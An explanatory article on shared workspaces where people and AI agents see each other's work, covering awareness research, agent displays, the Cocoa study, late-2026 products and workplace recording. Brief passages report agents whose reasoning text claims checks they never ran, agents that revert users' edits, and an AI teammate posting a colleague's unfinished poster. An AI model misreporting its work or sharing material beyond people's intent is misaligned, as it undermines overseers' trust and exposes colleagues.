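# Shared workspaces in which people and AI systems see each other's work as it happens

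## What does it mean for a person and an AI to see each other's work?

A shared workspace is a place, such as a document, design canvas or programming notebook, that more than one party can see and change. Many office workers know it from online documents in which a colleague's cursor moves as they type. Researchers in computer-supported cooperative work, which studies how people work together through computers, have examined shared workspaces since the 1980s to learn how one writer keeps track of what another is doing, and what goes wrong when she can't. In the 2020s, developers began adding AI systems to these workspaces, with tools that let the AI read and change the contents.

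Most use of AI still happens outside shared workspaces. A person sends a message and waits for the answer, or gives a task to an agent (an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or running code) and looks at the result. Here, saying that an AI "sees" something means only that the data reaches the model as input.

### One chart, three arrangements

An analyst finishing a report suspects that the third bar in a chart of quarterly sales is too tall. It is, because the spreadsheet behind the chart lists one order twice. Two other rows also look like duplicates, but in that case the customer really did place the same order twice. The analyst knows this, although it isn't recorded anywhere in the file.

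Suppose she uses a chat. She pastes in the rows and a picture of the chart, and writes that the third bar looks wrong. Until she presses send, the AI receives nothing, neither her half-written question nor the spreadsheet she scrolls through as she types. *Interaction Models*, a May 2026 announcement from the AI company Thinking Machines, states that a turn-based model also takes in nothing new while it generates its answer, unless the user interrupts it. The answer proposes deleting one row from each pair. She deletes one row, leaves the genuine orders alone and redraws the chart by hand. The AI has no access to the file, so it can't change the chart itself or see that she rejected half of its advice.

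Suppose the analyst hands the job to an agent and turns to something else. The agent can read more than the AI in the chat could, including the spreadsheet, the chart and the paragraph that quotes the sales figure, and it can edit them. It deletes one row from each pair, redraws the bar, updates the paragraph and writes a closing message. She could reconstruct these changes by comparing the old files with the new ones. Otherwise, she just sees a tidy chart whose third bar is now one order too short.

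In a live shared workspace, the spreadsheet and chart stay open in front of both. She sees the agent's marker move to the first pair, a row vanish and the bar drop. When the marker moves to the other pair and another row vanishes, she puts it back. This saves the chart only if she is looking at that part of the screen, the system passes her edit on to the agent, and the agent treats it as a correction rather than a fault to clean up. The last two conditions can fail. For *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an agent for the design program Figma that carried out each step visibly on the canvas, and gave it to ten professional designers. Five of them noticed that the agent had misread their task before it finished. But although the designers could watch the agent work, this version of the agent could not tell its own changes from theirs, and it sometimes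 misread or reverted their edits.

### Awareness without reports

The idea that people need a running sense of each other's work, and that the workspace itself can supply it, goes back to Dourish and Bellotti's *Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces* (1992). They defined awareness as an understanding of what others are doing that gives a context for one's own activity. It covers both the content of a colleague's contribution and its character, such as whether she is correcting spelling or rethinking the argument.

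Designers of earlier writing software had tried to make collaborators aware of each other's work in two ways. Some let people report what they had done, through channels such as annotations, email or an edit log. Others assigned roles, so that if the system listed a colleague as a reviewer who could only comment, everyone knew roughly what to expect of her. Dourish and Bellotti raised three objections. The burden falls on the person who writes the report or accepts the restricted role, while the benefit goes to the group. The sender decides what is worth reporting, although its relevance depends on what the receiver is doing. The sender also decides when to send the report, which may not be when the receiver needs it.

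Dourish and Bellotti's alternative was shared feedback, in which the system automatically collects information about each person's activity and shows it next to the work, where others can use it or ignore it. With Judy and Gary Olson they studied ShrEdit, a text editor in which several people could type into one document at once and see each other's text as it appeared. Groups of three designers sat in separate rooms with audio or video links and had 90 minutes to plan an unstaffed, round-the-clock post office. Dourish and Bellotti analysed the videotapes of four groups. The designers kept moving between working independently, talking, and focusing together on a single item, without any roles or reporting channels built into the software. A designer would stop typing, watch the others' text come in, and then join the debate or go back to her own part. Some groups made their own rules, and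 one group gave each member a window that only its owner typed into and everyone could read.

Dourish and Bellotti concluded that awareness picked up passively in this way avoids the problems of separate reports and fixed roles. The study supports this less strongly than its later fame might suggest. It had no comparison groups that used them, so the case rests on the three objections and the observation that four groups coped well without reports or roles. Some of the awareness also came from outside the page. Talk dominated the sessions, and designers often announced what they were about to do. ShrEdit did not show other people's cursors, which the designers complained about afterwards.

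An AI agent's closing message is a separate report of the kind Dourish and Bellotti criticised, but it takes almost no work to produce, so their objection about unrewarded labour mostly doesn't apply. The other two objections still do. If the message to the analyst reads "removed two duplicate rows", she has no reason to check which rows.

### What there is to know, and how people pick it up

Gutwin and Greenberg (2001), in *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware*, turned the general notion of awareness into something designers could use as a checklist. They defined workspace awareness as up-to-the-moment understanding of another person's interaction with a shared workspace. The framework is meant for groups of two to five people who make or arrange things on a medium-sized surface, such as slides on a light table, and who often shift between working alone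 and working together.

Their elements of awareness answer plain questions. For the present:

- Who: is anyone there, who is it, and who is making this change?
- What: what are they doing, as part of what goal, and to which object?
- Where: where are they working and looking, what can they see, and what can they reach?

The elements concerning the past cover how an object came to be in its present state, when things happened, and who was where doing what. Gutwin and Greenberg left out the future because beliefs about it depend on inference, and a display can't simply show them. In the chart example, most of the elements are easy to show, but the goal is difficult because a vanishing row looks the same whether the agent is removing a duplicate or clearing space for a new column.

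People gather this knowledge in three ways. First, they watch each other's bodies, which convey information unintentionally. Gutwin and Greenberg cite a study of pilots who spent over 60% of their time looking across at a crewmate's display while the crewmate was operating it. Second, people notice changes in the objects, which Gutwin and Greenberg, following earlier work, call feedthrough. For example, an air traffic controller who sees an aircraft's status switch from "approaching" to "landed" can infer what a colleague has just done. Third, people pay attention to deliberate messages, including overheard conversation and the commentary others mutter as they work.

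An AI agent has no body, so the first of these channels exists only if designers build a stand-in for one. Son and colleagues built a character that moved across the canvas to wherever the agent was working. Feedthrough happens automatically, since any edit changes the object, but a program can change forty cells in an instant. A person would take a minute to do the same by hand, which would give a watcher time to follow. Any such display also has two problems that Gutwin and Greenberg warned about. People may miss information placed inside the workspace if they are looking elsewhere, and they may misinterpret what they do notice.

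They listed five uses for workspace awareness. It helps people judge when to switch between working separately and together, say less, coordinate their actions, anticipate each other and offer help that suits the moment. An idea from the psychology of language explains why they can say less.

### Common ground

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and know that they share. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argued that every joint activity depends on it and that people must update it moment by moment through a process called grounding. A speaker presents something, and the listener gives evidence of understanding it, such as a nod, a relevant reply or continued attention. They move on when both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose. People also try to choose the way of grounding that takes the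 least combined effort in the medium they are using.

In a shared workspace the analyst can point at a bar and write "not this one". In the chat she has to describe the row, and hope that the AI picks out the same one. Clark and Brennan listed eight properties of a medium that affect such costs. Five of them bear most on the chart:

- copresence: both share the same surroundings
- cotemporality: one receives at roughly the moment the other produces
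- simultaneity: both can send and receive at once
- reviewability: the message stays available to read again
- revisability: the sender can revise before sending

The other three are visibility, audibility and sequentiality (turns cannot get out of order). Face-to-face talk has copresence, cotemporality and simultaneity but lacks reviewability and revisability. Letters and email have those two but lack the other three.

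Thinking Machines cites Clark and Brennan in support of live interaction, saying that communication improves with copresence, cotemporality and simultaneity. Clark and Brennan's chapter is more even-handed. When a medium lacks one of these properties, people use other techniques, which make some parts of communicating harder and others easier. In conversation, listeners read meaning into pauses, so speakers rush out sentences that they then have to repair, while a letter writer can take all afternoon. On this account, a live workspace makes pointing easier and correction quicker, but it also makes people hurry and takes more of their attention.

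Common ground has to be mutual, and this is where AI partners are weakest. *An Exploratory Study on How AI Awareness Impacts Human-AI Design Collaboration* (2025) describes equipping an AI with awareness as underexplored, even though there is abundant research on awareness among people. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (2026), a survey of AI agents in scientific work, uses common ground and awareness as two of its three dimensions for analysing how people and agents coordinate.

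### When should the AI act?

An AI that can see the analyst's work still needs some rule for when to step in. Horvitz's classic paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), sets out twelve principles for systems in which either the user or the system may take the lead. Among other things, such a system should allow for uncertainty about what the user wants, time its actions to the user's attention, ask a question when it is worth the interruption, be easy to call up and dismiss, and do less when it is unsure.

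His test case was LookOut, which read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that she would want to schedule an appointment. Depending on that estimate it did nothing, asked, or went ahead and filled in a calendar entry for her to correct. The decision between acting and not acting comes down to expected value. Let *p* be the probability that the user has the goal in question. Let *b* be how much better it is to act than to hold back if she does have it, and *c* how much worse it is to act if she doesn't. Acting has the higher expected value when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, that is, when *p* exceeds the threshold

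*p\** = *c* / (*b* + *c*).

For example, if removing a true duplicate is worth 0.3 and removing a genuine order is worth −0.6 (both numbers are invented), the threshold on the chart is 0.6 / 0.9, or two thirds. An agent that estimates *p* at one half should leave the row alone or ask. The rule is only as good as the estimate of *p*, which has to come from evidence about the person. LookOut based its estimate on one email. An agent in a shared workspace could also use what the analyst has just edited, selected or restored, if the system passes it on.

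### Seeing, seeing live and acting

People who call an interface collaborative may mean that each side can see the other's work, that each can see it as it happens, or that each can change it. In practice, an interface can have some of these properties without the others.

Collaborators can see each other's work without watching it live. Dourish and Bellotti gave the example of the change bar, a mark in the margin that shows which text has changed since the reader last looked. They imagined a workspace that showed past changes to people who arrived late and current changes to those who were present.

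Being able to see someone's work does not bring the right to act on it. Gutwin and Greenberg distinguished a person's view (what she can see) from her reach (what she can change). In Solveit, a programming and writing environment from the company Answer.AI, the AI has a nearly complete view of the user's work but a restricted reach. Whitaker (2025) writes in *Launching Solveit, the antidote to AI fatigue* that the AI should see everything exactly as the human does "and vice versa", and that both should have the same tools. By design, though, code that the AI suggests does not enter the user's work or run until the user puts it there. According to *A Guide to Solveit Features* (2025), users can also hide messages from the AI, and the AI responds to prompts, so it consults its view of the work when the user asks for something.

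Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) classify systems by who may act and, separately, by whether the parties must take turns. CowPilot, a web-browsing system, lets both the person and the agent act, but in turns. At each step the user can pause the agent, reject its action or take a different one. *Collaborative Gym*, Shao and colleagues' software framework for testing agents that work with people, does not require turns. It divides the workspace into public parts, such as a shared editor, and private ones, such as one party's search window, so neither side sees everything. Because an agent cannot watch the screen as a person does, the framework has to notify it of each change.

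| Arrangement | What each side sees | Live? | Who may change the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat in turns | The messages, plus whatever the person pastes in | The person can watch the reply appear; the AI takes in nothing until the next message | The person |
| Task for an agent, review at the end | The agent sees the files; the person sees the result and a report | No | The agent during the run, the person afterwards |
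| Solveit | Code, notes and prompts, except what the user hides from the AI | The AI reads the page when the user prompts it | The person; the AI's code waits for her approval |
| Collaborative Gym | The public parts | Yes, with notifications for the agent | Both, at any time |

### Four claims

Advocates of live workspaces make four claims in their favor, and each implies a different comparison. Two of the sources, Thinking Machines and Answer.AI, build products based on the ideas they defend.

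1. Live sharing gives better results than taking turns. Thinking Machines argues that turn-taking narrows the channel between the two sides, so that less of a person's knowledge, intent and judgement reaches the model and the person can understand less of the model's work. The comparison is with the same person and the same AI working in turns.

2. The pair outperforms the better of the two alone. Shao and colleagues write that effective collaboration could achieve more than either side by itself, because their expertise is complementary. Researchers call this synergy, which asks for more than augmentation, where the person merely does better with the AI than without it.

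3. People catch errors sooner. Whitaker holds that writing a few lines at a time and inspecting each output makes it much easier to catch most mistakes early. Son and colleagues' designers, who spotted misreadings while the agent was still drawing, are a case of the same thing on a canvas. Here the comparison is with reviewing finished work.

4. People keep their understanding of the work. Whitaker warns that someone who lets an AI write the code learns nothing and accumulates more and more code that she does not understand, while someone who works in small steps, and stops to explore whatever is unfamiliar, gets better with each task. The comparison is with handing the work over, and the effect would show only later, when she has to change the code or solve the next problem herself.

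## How does a person see what an AI is doing while it works?

All four claims depend on the person being able to tell what the agent is doing. Software can show her the agent's position and plan, each change as it happens, a comparison of before and after, a log of the operations the agent ran, or its written account of its reasoning. A plan appears before the agent changes anything, while a comparison usually appears after a batch of changes. This timing matters most when the agent can do something irreversible, such as sending an email, because the person can stop it only if the display comes first.

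### A marker, and the changes themselves

A cursor or marker labeled with the agent's name works like the ones that show colleagues in an online document. The person can see at a glance who is there and where, but little else. When the marker stops beside the analyst's second pair of rows, she knows that the agent is busy there, but not that it is about to delete one of them.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) describes a trial of Codellaborator, an experimental code editor that gave the AI its own cursor and text caret. Eight participants said the AI's presence made them more aware of its actions and intentions, and it also helped people tell which code the AI had written. Four found it distracting, and two thought it took up too much of the screen. Participants felt less aware of the AI in a version that acted unprompted without these signs of presence than they did with an assistant that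 only answered requests. This is probably because someone who has just asked for help already knows what the AI is working on. These results show how aware participants felt, which may differ from how much they actually knew.

The writers in *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026) worked with an agent whose cursor moved through the document as though it were reading and editing. Waiting for its next move distracted some of them, while one stopped noticing it after an initial jolt. The cursor also made the agent easier to understand and predict, and one writer said it helped them know where the AI was reviewing. But it may not be a reliable guide to that, because a language model receives a passage as a block of input instead of reading line by line, and a cursor gliding over a paragraph is an animation that the designers added. A cursor that marks where an edit lands is more reliable, because the person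 can see the edit.

Software can also carry out the agent's operations one by one while the person watches, as Son and colleagues' agent did on the design canvas. The person has nothing extra to read, but they have to watch for as long as the agent acts. If the software slows the agent to one spreadsheet cell a second so that they can follow, changing four thousand cells takes over an hour. They see what the agent changed, but not what it read or why it acted. Whether people who watch catch more errors is a separate question.

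### Diffs and logs

A diff shows the differences between two versions of a file, usually with removed text in red and added text in green. For the analyst, it would show the two rows the agent deleted and the new figure in the paragraph. She can read it when it suits her. But a diff shows only the net change, so if the agent deletes five rows and then restores three, only two deletions appear. It also omits what the agent read and any effects outside the compared files.

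In *Replacing Pull Requests with Delta* (2026), Nathan Sobo writes that the changes developers ask each other to review have "mushroomed" and that reviewers don't see the decisions behind them. Sobo co-founded Zed Industries, which makes Delta, a workspace for programming with agents, so he has a commercial interest in both complaints. But the first is to be expected, because diffs get longer as agents write more code.

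A more detailed record solves this problem. Git, the standard system for keeping versions of code, stores a snapshot each time a developer commits her work. DeltaDB, the database behind Delta, stores every operation between commits (Sobo 2026, *Software Is Made Between Commits*) and links each edit to the conversation that produced it (Scandurra 2026, *Building fine-grained version control for agents with Rust and Durable Objects*). A reviewer could then find all five deletions and the request that led to them.

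An agent can also keep its contribution beside the work until someone wants it. Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2025), in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, built a shared editor in which agents answered in comments, and all the co-writers could see which agents existed and what tasks they had. Thirty people in 14 teams used it for a week. They treated the profile that defined an agent as belonging to its creator, but the agents and their output as shared. With comments, people don't have to search the text for changes, but someone still has to read each comment and decide what to do with it.

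Diffs and comments show what the agent produced, and a log of tool calls also shows what it consulted. A tool call is a request that the model writes and the surrounding software carries out, such as reading a file, running a script or searching the web. The log lists each call soon after it happens, often with its result. To find out whether the agent looked at the order numbers before deleting the rows, the analyst can check whether an earlier call read that column. If one did, she knows that the numbers reached the model, but not whether they affected its decision.

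Logs are slow to read because a long task can produce hundreds of entries, most of them routine. A single entry may also record a script that rewrites a hundred files. Sobo (2026), in *Introducing Delta*, complains that most tools handle this volume by collapsing diffs and truncating or summarizing transcripts. Delta shows diffs and transcripts in full, so people won't miss something because the tool hid it, but they still have a long transcript to read.

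### Why reasoning text is weaker evidence

Many models write out some reasoning before they act, and software can show it as it appears. The text is in ordinary language and describes the agent's goal, which a person can't see from the change itself. For example, an analyst who reads "these two orders match, so I will remove one" has a chance to step in before the agent deletes the row.

An agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence of what it is doing than its actions are. When an agent deletes a row, the row is gone from the file whatever the model writes about it, and the software that carried out the deletion can record it independently. Reasoning text has no such check, since it is more output from the same model. It does influence the work somewhat, because the model takes its earlier text as input when it produces the next step. But the text may leave out things that affected that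 step or describe things the model didn't do. For example, a model can write that it compared the order numbers when the log contains no call that read them. The same sensible text could also come before a deletion based on a careful comparison or one that came from a general tendency to remove anything that looks repeated.

An explanation the person asks for afterwards is even weaker evidence. One advantage of DeltaDB, according to Scandurra, is that a developer can point at some code and ask the agent that wrote it why it looks the way it does. The model answers from the recorded conversation and the code, and has no other memory of the computation that produced them. If the record contains the reason, the model can summarize it, but otherwise its answer is a guess that may read just as well.

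A worrying line of reasoning deserves more weight than a reassuring one. If the agent writes that it will delete rows it hasn't compared, the analyst has good reason to stop it, but if it writes that it has compared them, the analyst should check the log.

### Cocoa: a plan that both sides edit

A plan states in words what the agent intends to do. Software can let the person change the plan before the agent starts, then make the agent follow it. A plan is short enough to read in a few seconds, but it leaves out how the agent will carry out each step and how well.

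In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) built a document editor for scientific researchers around such a plan. They first talked to nine doctoral students about the students' project planning documents. The students wanted help finding and understanding papers, but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning and synthesis themselves, partly because that work gives them ideas.

In Cocoa, a researcher highlights a question in her notes. The agent reads the whole document and proposes several plans, and the one she picks becomes a bulleted list on the page. She can reword, add or delete steps, and a switch on each step assigns it to her or to the agent. In Feng and colleagues' example, a researcher who is new to a topic gives the agent the broad search for papers, but chooses the starting papers and draws connections between them herself. If a user changes a step so much that the later ones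 no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces them.

The user runs the plan as she would a computational notebook, a document with blocks of code that she can run one at a time. She can run a single step and inspect the result, or run everything, and the agent will stop when it reaches a step she has to do herself. A symbol beside each step shows whether it is waiting, running, complete or in need of her input. Steps can't run out of order, because later ones may depend on earlier ones.

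She can also revise the agent's output midway. Clicking a completed step opens a side panel where papers, authors and topics appear as cards, and text appears in an editable box. If the agent finds twelve papers and she removes three and adds one it missed, the next step starts from her list of ten. If she reruns a step, the agent reruns the rest of the plan. She can switch a step to herself and do it by hand. Her own steps use the same panel, so the agent continues from whatever she puts there. At the end, Cocoa places a collapsed panel with the final result under the plan.

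Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with a chat window beside the same editor. Both systems used the same agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the same tools for searching the scientific literature. Between October and December 2024, 14 doctoral students and two postdocs in computer science or related fields used each system for about 25 minutes on open questions from their own projects. The order of the two systems varied.

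| Measure | Chat | Cocoa | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I could easily steer the system" (median, 1–5) | 3 | 4 | Yes (*p* = 0.005) |
| Ease of use (median, 1–5) | 4.5 | 4 | No |
| Usefulness of the output (median, 1–5) | 3.5 | 3.5 | No |
| Time spent only inspecting output | 54.1% | 33.6% | Yes (*p* < 0.001) |
| Time spent revising output | 3.1% | 15.2% | Yes (*p* < 0.001) |
| Time spent planning | 17.4% | 21.5% | No |

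No participant rated Cocoa as harder to steer than the chat. Across 86 completed steps, participants made 28 edits and 15 reassignments, and added 12 steps. They deleted about two of the roughly 13 items the agent produced per step. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agent was reasonably precise, but they did not check how many items were wrong, and participants who didn't look closely would also have deleted few.

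People did not rate the results as more useful when they had more control, but with 16 participants the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The study also can't separate the effects of Cocoa's plan, assignment switch and editable outputs, because the chat lacked all three. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing Cocoa with a version that has an editable plan but can't run it step by step.

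In the lab, most participants gave nearly every step to the agent, some out of curiosity and some because time was short. Seven of them then agreed to use Cocoa for a week on their own projects, with a target of at least 90 minutes. They kept more steps for themselves during that week, such as making strategic decisions, developing arguments, running experiments and reading papers closely. One participant often kept the last step because it held the project's main new idea and they didn't trust the agent with something nobody had done before. All seven found Cocoa especially helpful for finding and synthesizing literature. But the field study had no comparison system, and people who liked Cocoa in the lab were probably more likely to come back. Agents have also improved a lot since GPT-4o, so researchers today might divide the work differently.

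During the week, several participants also wanted to see what context the agent was using, which the plan didn't show. One couldn't tell whether the agent drew on other plans they had made, though it did. When Cocoa replans, it overwrites outdated steps, so participants sometimes lost steps whose output they still wanted to consult.

Feng and colleagues also argue that a plan made in advance helps with oversight, because the person can spot a risky step, such as one that involves passwords, and assign it to herself. They warn that the alternative, having her approve each action as it comes up, can turn into rubber-stamping.

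### Products in late 2026

Commercial workspaces combine these displays in different ways. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) presents ChatGPT as a shared surface where people and agents can collaborate. The main feature for this collaboration is ChatGPT Space, where people and AI edit the same pages, according to Keverenge's *ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* (2026). The details about Space below come from two press accounts, TechRadar's *I tried ChatGPT Space, OpenAI’s answer to Google Docs* and KultureGeek's *ChatGPT Space arrive sur Plus*. Those about canvas, an older editing space in ChatGPT, come from OpenAI Academy's *Canvas* (2025, updated May 2026).

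The other two products are for programmers. Cursor, which makes a code editor, opened its Projects feature to teams in beta in November 2026, as Khandelwal describes in *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer*. Delta has been in public beta since September.

| Product | What the person sees | What the AI sees | Is it live? | Can both edit at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Space | The page, its comments, and the edits of people and ChatGPT | The page, and whatever the user's connected services permit | Between people, yes; ChatGPT edits on request or updates pages automatically | Several people can; the press accounts describe ChatGPT editing when someone asks |
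| ChatGPT canvas | The document and ChatGPT's suggestions and edits | The document, with the person's feedback and highlighted passages | Yes, according to OpenAI | OpenAI describes real-time editing of one document, without saying whether both can type at once |
| Cursor Projects | A board with everyone's tasks, what each agent is working on, and the code change behind each task; shared documents | The shared documents, decisions from other chats, and its own user's chat | The board stays up to date; each person's chat with the agents is separate | Khandelwal doesn't say |
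| Delta | The whole conversation, including reasoning text, plans and full diffs; a synchronized copy of the code | The conversation, the code, and the comments that people send it | Yes, for both conversation and code | Yes, many people and agents in the same files |

Live workspaces show quite different amounts of detail. An engineer using Cursor's board can see that a designer's agent is reworking the product page, but she has to open the code change to see how. In Delta, she can join the designer's conversation and follow the edits as they arrive. Delta also connects to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a colleague can take over a session in the middle of a task, as Lyons (2026) describes in *The Diff*.

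A display that shows a team what an agent is doing also shows them what the person directing it is doing. In *Please Stop Sending Me Google Docs*, a post on Delta's own blog, Dethlefsen (2026) warns that colleagues will see each other's half-formed ideas and stupid questions, and advises anyone who minds to start in private. ChatGPT Space keeps each participant's chats and personal memory private, but KultureGeek notes that anything ChatGPT writes from them onto a shared page becomes visible to everyone who can read that page.

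## How does an AI see what a person is doing, and what does that cost the person?

The analyst can see the agent's marker while she types, but an agent built on an ordinary language model can't see her changes while the model is generating. If she restores a row one second after the model starts, the restored row can't affect the output until the model receives its next input. Agents work in many short steps, and software calls the model again after each action, so the next input usually comes soon, and the software determines what it contains.

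### Getting a change to the model

The software can reread the whole workspace before each step, so the model starts each step from the current state, but long inputs are slow and expensive to process. Suppose the analyst's spreadsheet has 4,000 rows of about 20 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text). One reading takes about 80,000 tokens, and a task of fifty steps takes about four million, even if she changes only one cell. The new copy also doesn't show which cell she changed.

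Comparing snapshots deals with both problems. The software keeps a copy of what the model last received, compares it with the current version and passes on the differences. But like the diffs that people read, the comparison misses anything she does and undoes between snapshots.

An editor can fill that gap by sending events, records of each insertion, deletion or selection as it happens. But typing produces several events a second, and most of them mean nothing alone. Someone has to write rules, called a notification protocol, for which events to bundle, which to drop and which should trigger the model. This also works only in programs that can report their events, and many can't.

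Screen capture works with any program because the software only takes pictures of the display. The model receives only what is visible, so in a spreadsheet it misses the formula behind a cell and the rows further down. It also receives anything else on the screen, such as an email from the person's doctor.

All four methods deliver new input between bursts of generation. A full-duplex model takes in input while it produces output, and most of the early work on such models concerned speech. *Enabling Proactive Spoken Turns via a Generalized Style-Aware Full-Duplex Framework* (2026) distinguishes full-duplex from half-duplex models by what they can work from at each step. If a user speaks from step 0 until step *T*, a half-duplex model has nothing to work from until *T*. At any step *t*, a full-duplex model works from everything that it and the user have said before *t*, and either speaks or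 waits.

Thinking Machines applies this to audio, video and text together. Its model alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of input and generating 200 milliseconds of output. These slices are too short for long reasoning, so the model sends harder work, along with the whole conversation, to a slower model in the background and works in the results as they arrive. *JoyAI-VL-Interaction* (2026) describes a similar pair of models, but with vision as the main input and speech as a replaceable add-on, which is closer to what a shared workspace needs.

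Most of the evidence for these models comes from conversation. On a benchmark that plays recorded speech with interruptions and background talk, Thinking Machines reports a score of 77.8 for its model and 54.3 for the best rival. On spoken questions about short video clips, its model answered 54.0% correctly, and five of the six rival configurations did better. Neither test involves a document or a canvas. An hour of work comes to thousands of slices, and Thinking Machines says very long sessions still need careful management. *Built In Conversational Interactivity* (2026) notes that the company had not disclosed how much input the model can hold at once.

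### How Collaborative Gym does it

Collaborative Gym, the test framework that Shao and colleagues built, shows what software can do for an ordinary model that reads and then answers. Every action in the workspace, whoever takes it, goes through one call:

`obs, reward, done, private = env.step(role, action)`

The `role` is who is acting, and the `action` is what they are doing, such as updating the text editor or running a notebook cell. The environment carries out the action and returns what the workspace now looks like (`obs`), a score for the task (`reward`), whether the task is over (`done`), and whether the change concerns only the party that made it (`private`).

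The designer of each task decides which parts are private. In the travel-planning task, only the search windows are private. In the data-analysis task, nothing is private, so both parties see the tables, the notebook and the editor. Keeping some parts private protects the person, but it also gives the agent less evidence of what the person needs. If a traveller searches for hotels with step-free access, the agent doesn't see that search, so she has to tell it what she needs.

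Four kinds of event trigger a notification:

- a change to a public part, which notifies everyone
- a change to a private part, which notifies only its owner
- a new message, which notifies the recipients
- a period of inactivity longer than a set limit, which notifies everyone

Each party also has two actions for coordinating. `SendTeammateMessage` sends a message, and either side can send several in a row without waiting for a reply. `WaitTeammateContinue` signals that the party is present but has chosen to do nothing for now, and it resets the inactivity clock without notifying anyone. The agent runs only when a notification arrives, so without the inactivity event, a person and an agent could wait for each other forever.

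Suppose the analyst is using the data-analysis task and corrects "sales rose 12%" to "sales rose 9%" in the editor. Her edit reaches the agent as follows:

1. She types. Nothing reaches the agent until the web application packages the edit as an `EditorUpdate` action and sends it to the environment with her role attached.
2. The environment resets the inactivity clock and checks whether the action is a message or a wait. It is neither, so the environment calls `env.step`.
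3. The editor now holds the new sentence. Because the editor is public, `private` comes back false.
4. The environment sends each party the current state of everything that party may see, on a separate channel for each.
5. A small program wrapped around the agent picks up the notification and assembles a prompt from the task description, the agent's own notes, the state of the workspace and the chat history.
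6. The model runs once to decide whether to add, edit or delete a note.
7. It runs again to choose between acting on the task, sending a message and doing nothing.
8. If it chooses to act or send a message, it runs a third time to write the action or message. The wrapper sends this back to the environment, where it goes through the same steps as her edit.

So in Collaborative Gym, events determine when the model looks, and rereading determines what it receives. The notification includes the new sentence but doesn't show that 12 became 9. The model can treat her edit as a correction only if something else in its prompt, such as a note, preserves the old figure. If each call in steps 6 to 8 takes four seconds, the agent acts twelve seconds after her edit, and she may have changed the sentence again by then.

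An agent may not use a change even after receiving it. In 40% of sessions with real people, Shao and colleagues found failures of situational awareness, such as agents treating each request as an isolated task.

### What the software captures and keeps

Horvitz's rule gives a system a reason to collect more evidence about the person. But a record of what the analyst selects, deletes and restores also shows how fast she works and how often she changes her mind, and her employer might want that information.

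The size of this record depends largely on how it is captured. Collaborative Gym's agent receives the public parts of the workspace and the messages. Screen capture records everything on the screen, and a company may keep the recording. Microsoft Recall, a Windows feature that lets people search their own past activity, takes a picture of the screen every few seconds. According to *PerceptFence* (2026), early versions did not filter out sensitive content, and Microsoft added optional filtering for recognizable credentials after criticism from the public and security researchers.

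*PerceptFence* proposes a filter that sits between a shared screen and an AI assistant and checks each frame and each utterance. The usual safeguard is a permission that the person grants once, at the start of a session, before she knows everything the screen will show. The filter's tests used invented inputs instead of a live screen, so they don't show how much it would miss in practice.

Workers' reactions to screen recording became very public at Meta in 2026. The company's Model Capability Initiative recorded employees' work to train AI models. It was not a shared workspace, and employees got no help with their work in return. The software, which Meta announced to staff in April, captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. An analysis from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ adds that it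 covered hundreds of websites, including Slack and GitHub, that US staff could not opt out, and that several employees called it "dystopian" in internal messages.

More than 1,800 Meta employees signed a petition to scrap the company's programme for turning their activity into AI data, according to Mathur (2026) in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*. They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to build their replacements. In June, Meta let them pause the recording for up to half an hour at a time, which helps only if they can predict when something sensitive will appear. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, reports that they could also ask to be excluded permanently, though he doubted that Meta would grant every request.

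Later that month, Meta suspended the programme. Mathur, citing Business Insider, writes that an engineer had discovered that people across the company could open the data, including private conversations. Geo News' *Meta suspends controversial worker monitoring program* (2026), citing Wired, reports that a Meta spokesperson said there was no indication that employees had improperly accessed anything. Both accounts can be true, since the data could have been open to the whole company without anyone looking at it, but the people recorded could not tell whether anyone had.

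The Meta case is poor evidence about tools that record people in order to help them. A petition counts only people who object, and these employees objected to several things, including the lack of choice and the threat to their jobs. A survey in *REMORA* (2026) is more relevant, although it concerns a voice assistant that helps people remember conversations. Of 50 respondents, 46 were at least slightly concerned about privacy, yet 32 answered "yes" or "maybe" to an assistant that listened with their consent, so at least 28 were both concerned and open to the idea. *REMORA* takes this to mean that people mind losing control of the record more than they mind the recording. That is plausible, but the sample is small, and people who answer "maybe" about a hypothetical device may not use a real one.

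### An AI "teammate" in the team's chat

When an agent joins a team, the problem also involves the person's colleagues. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied Team Agent, an AI agent used at an unnamed large technology company. Team Agent had its own account, as an employee would, and took part in teams' chats, documents and code. It responded when people tagged it and also acted unprompted, for example by filing a bug report after a problem came up in chat. More than 20 teams used it, and it wrote more than 11,000 responses over five months. Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 people from 11 teams in June and July 2026, deliberately including both enthusiasts and critics.

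On paper, people had a lot of control over what the agent could see:

- Every member of a team signed a consent agreement before it joined.
- A team administrator chose the folders, documents and bug lists that it could open by default, and individuals could share further files with it as they would with a colleague.
- It could start private conversations only with people on an approved list.
- Adding the tag #NoAgent to a message, document or bug prevented the agent from reading it.
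- The developers kept one-to-one conversations with the agent out of what it could draw on in group chats.

These controls governed access, but much of the trouble came from what the agent did with material it was allowed to open. One participant had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how the poster was going, the participant replied that they couldn't wait to show everyone, and Team Agent posted the link to it. Gutwin and Greenberg's distinction between view and reach leaves out a third kind of permission, which covers who someone may share what they have seen with.

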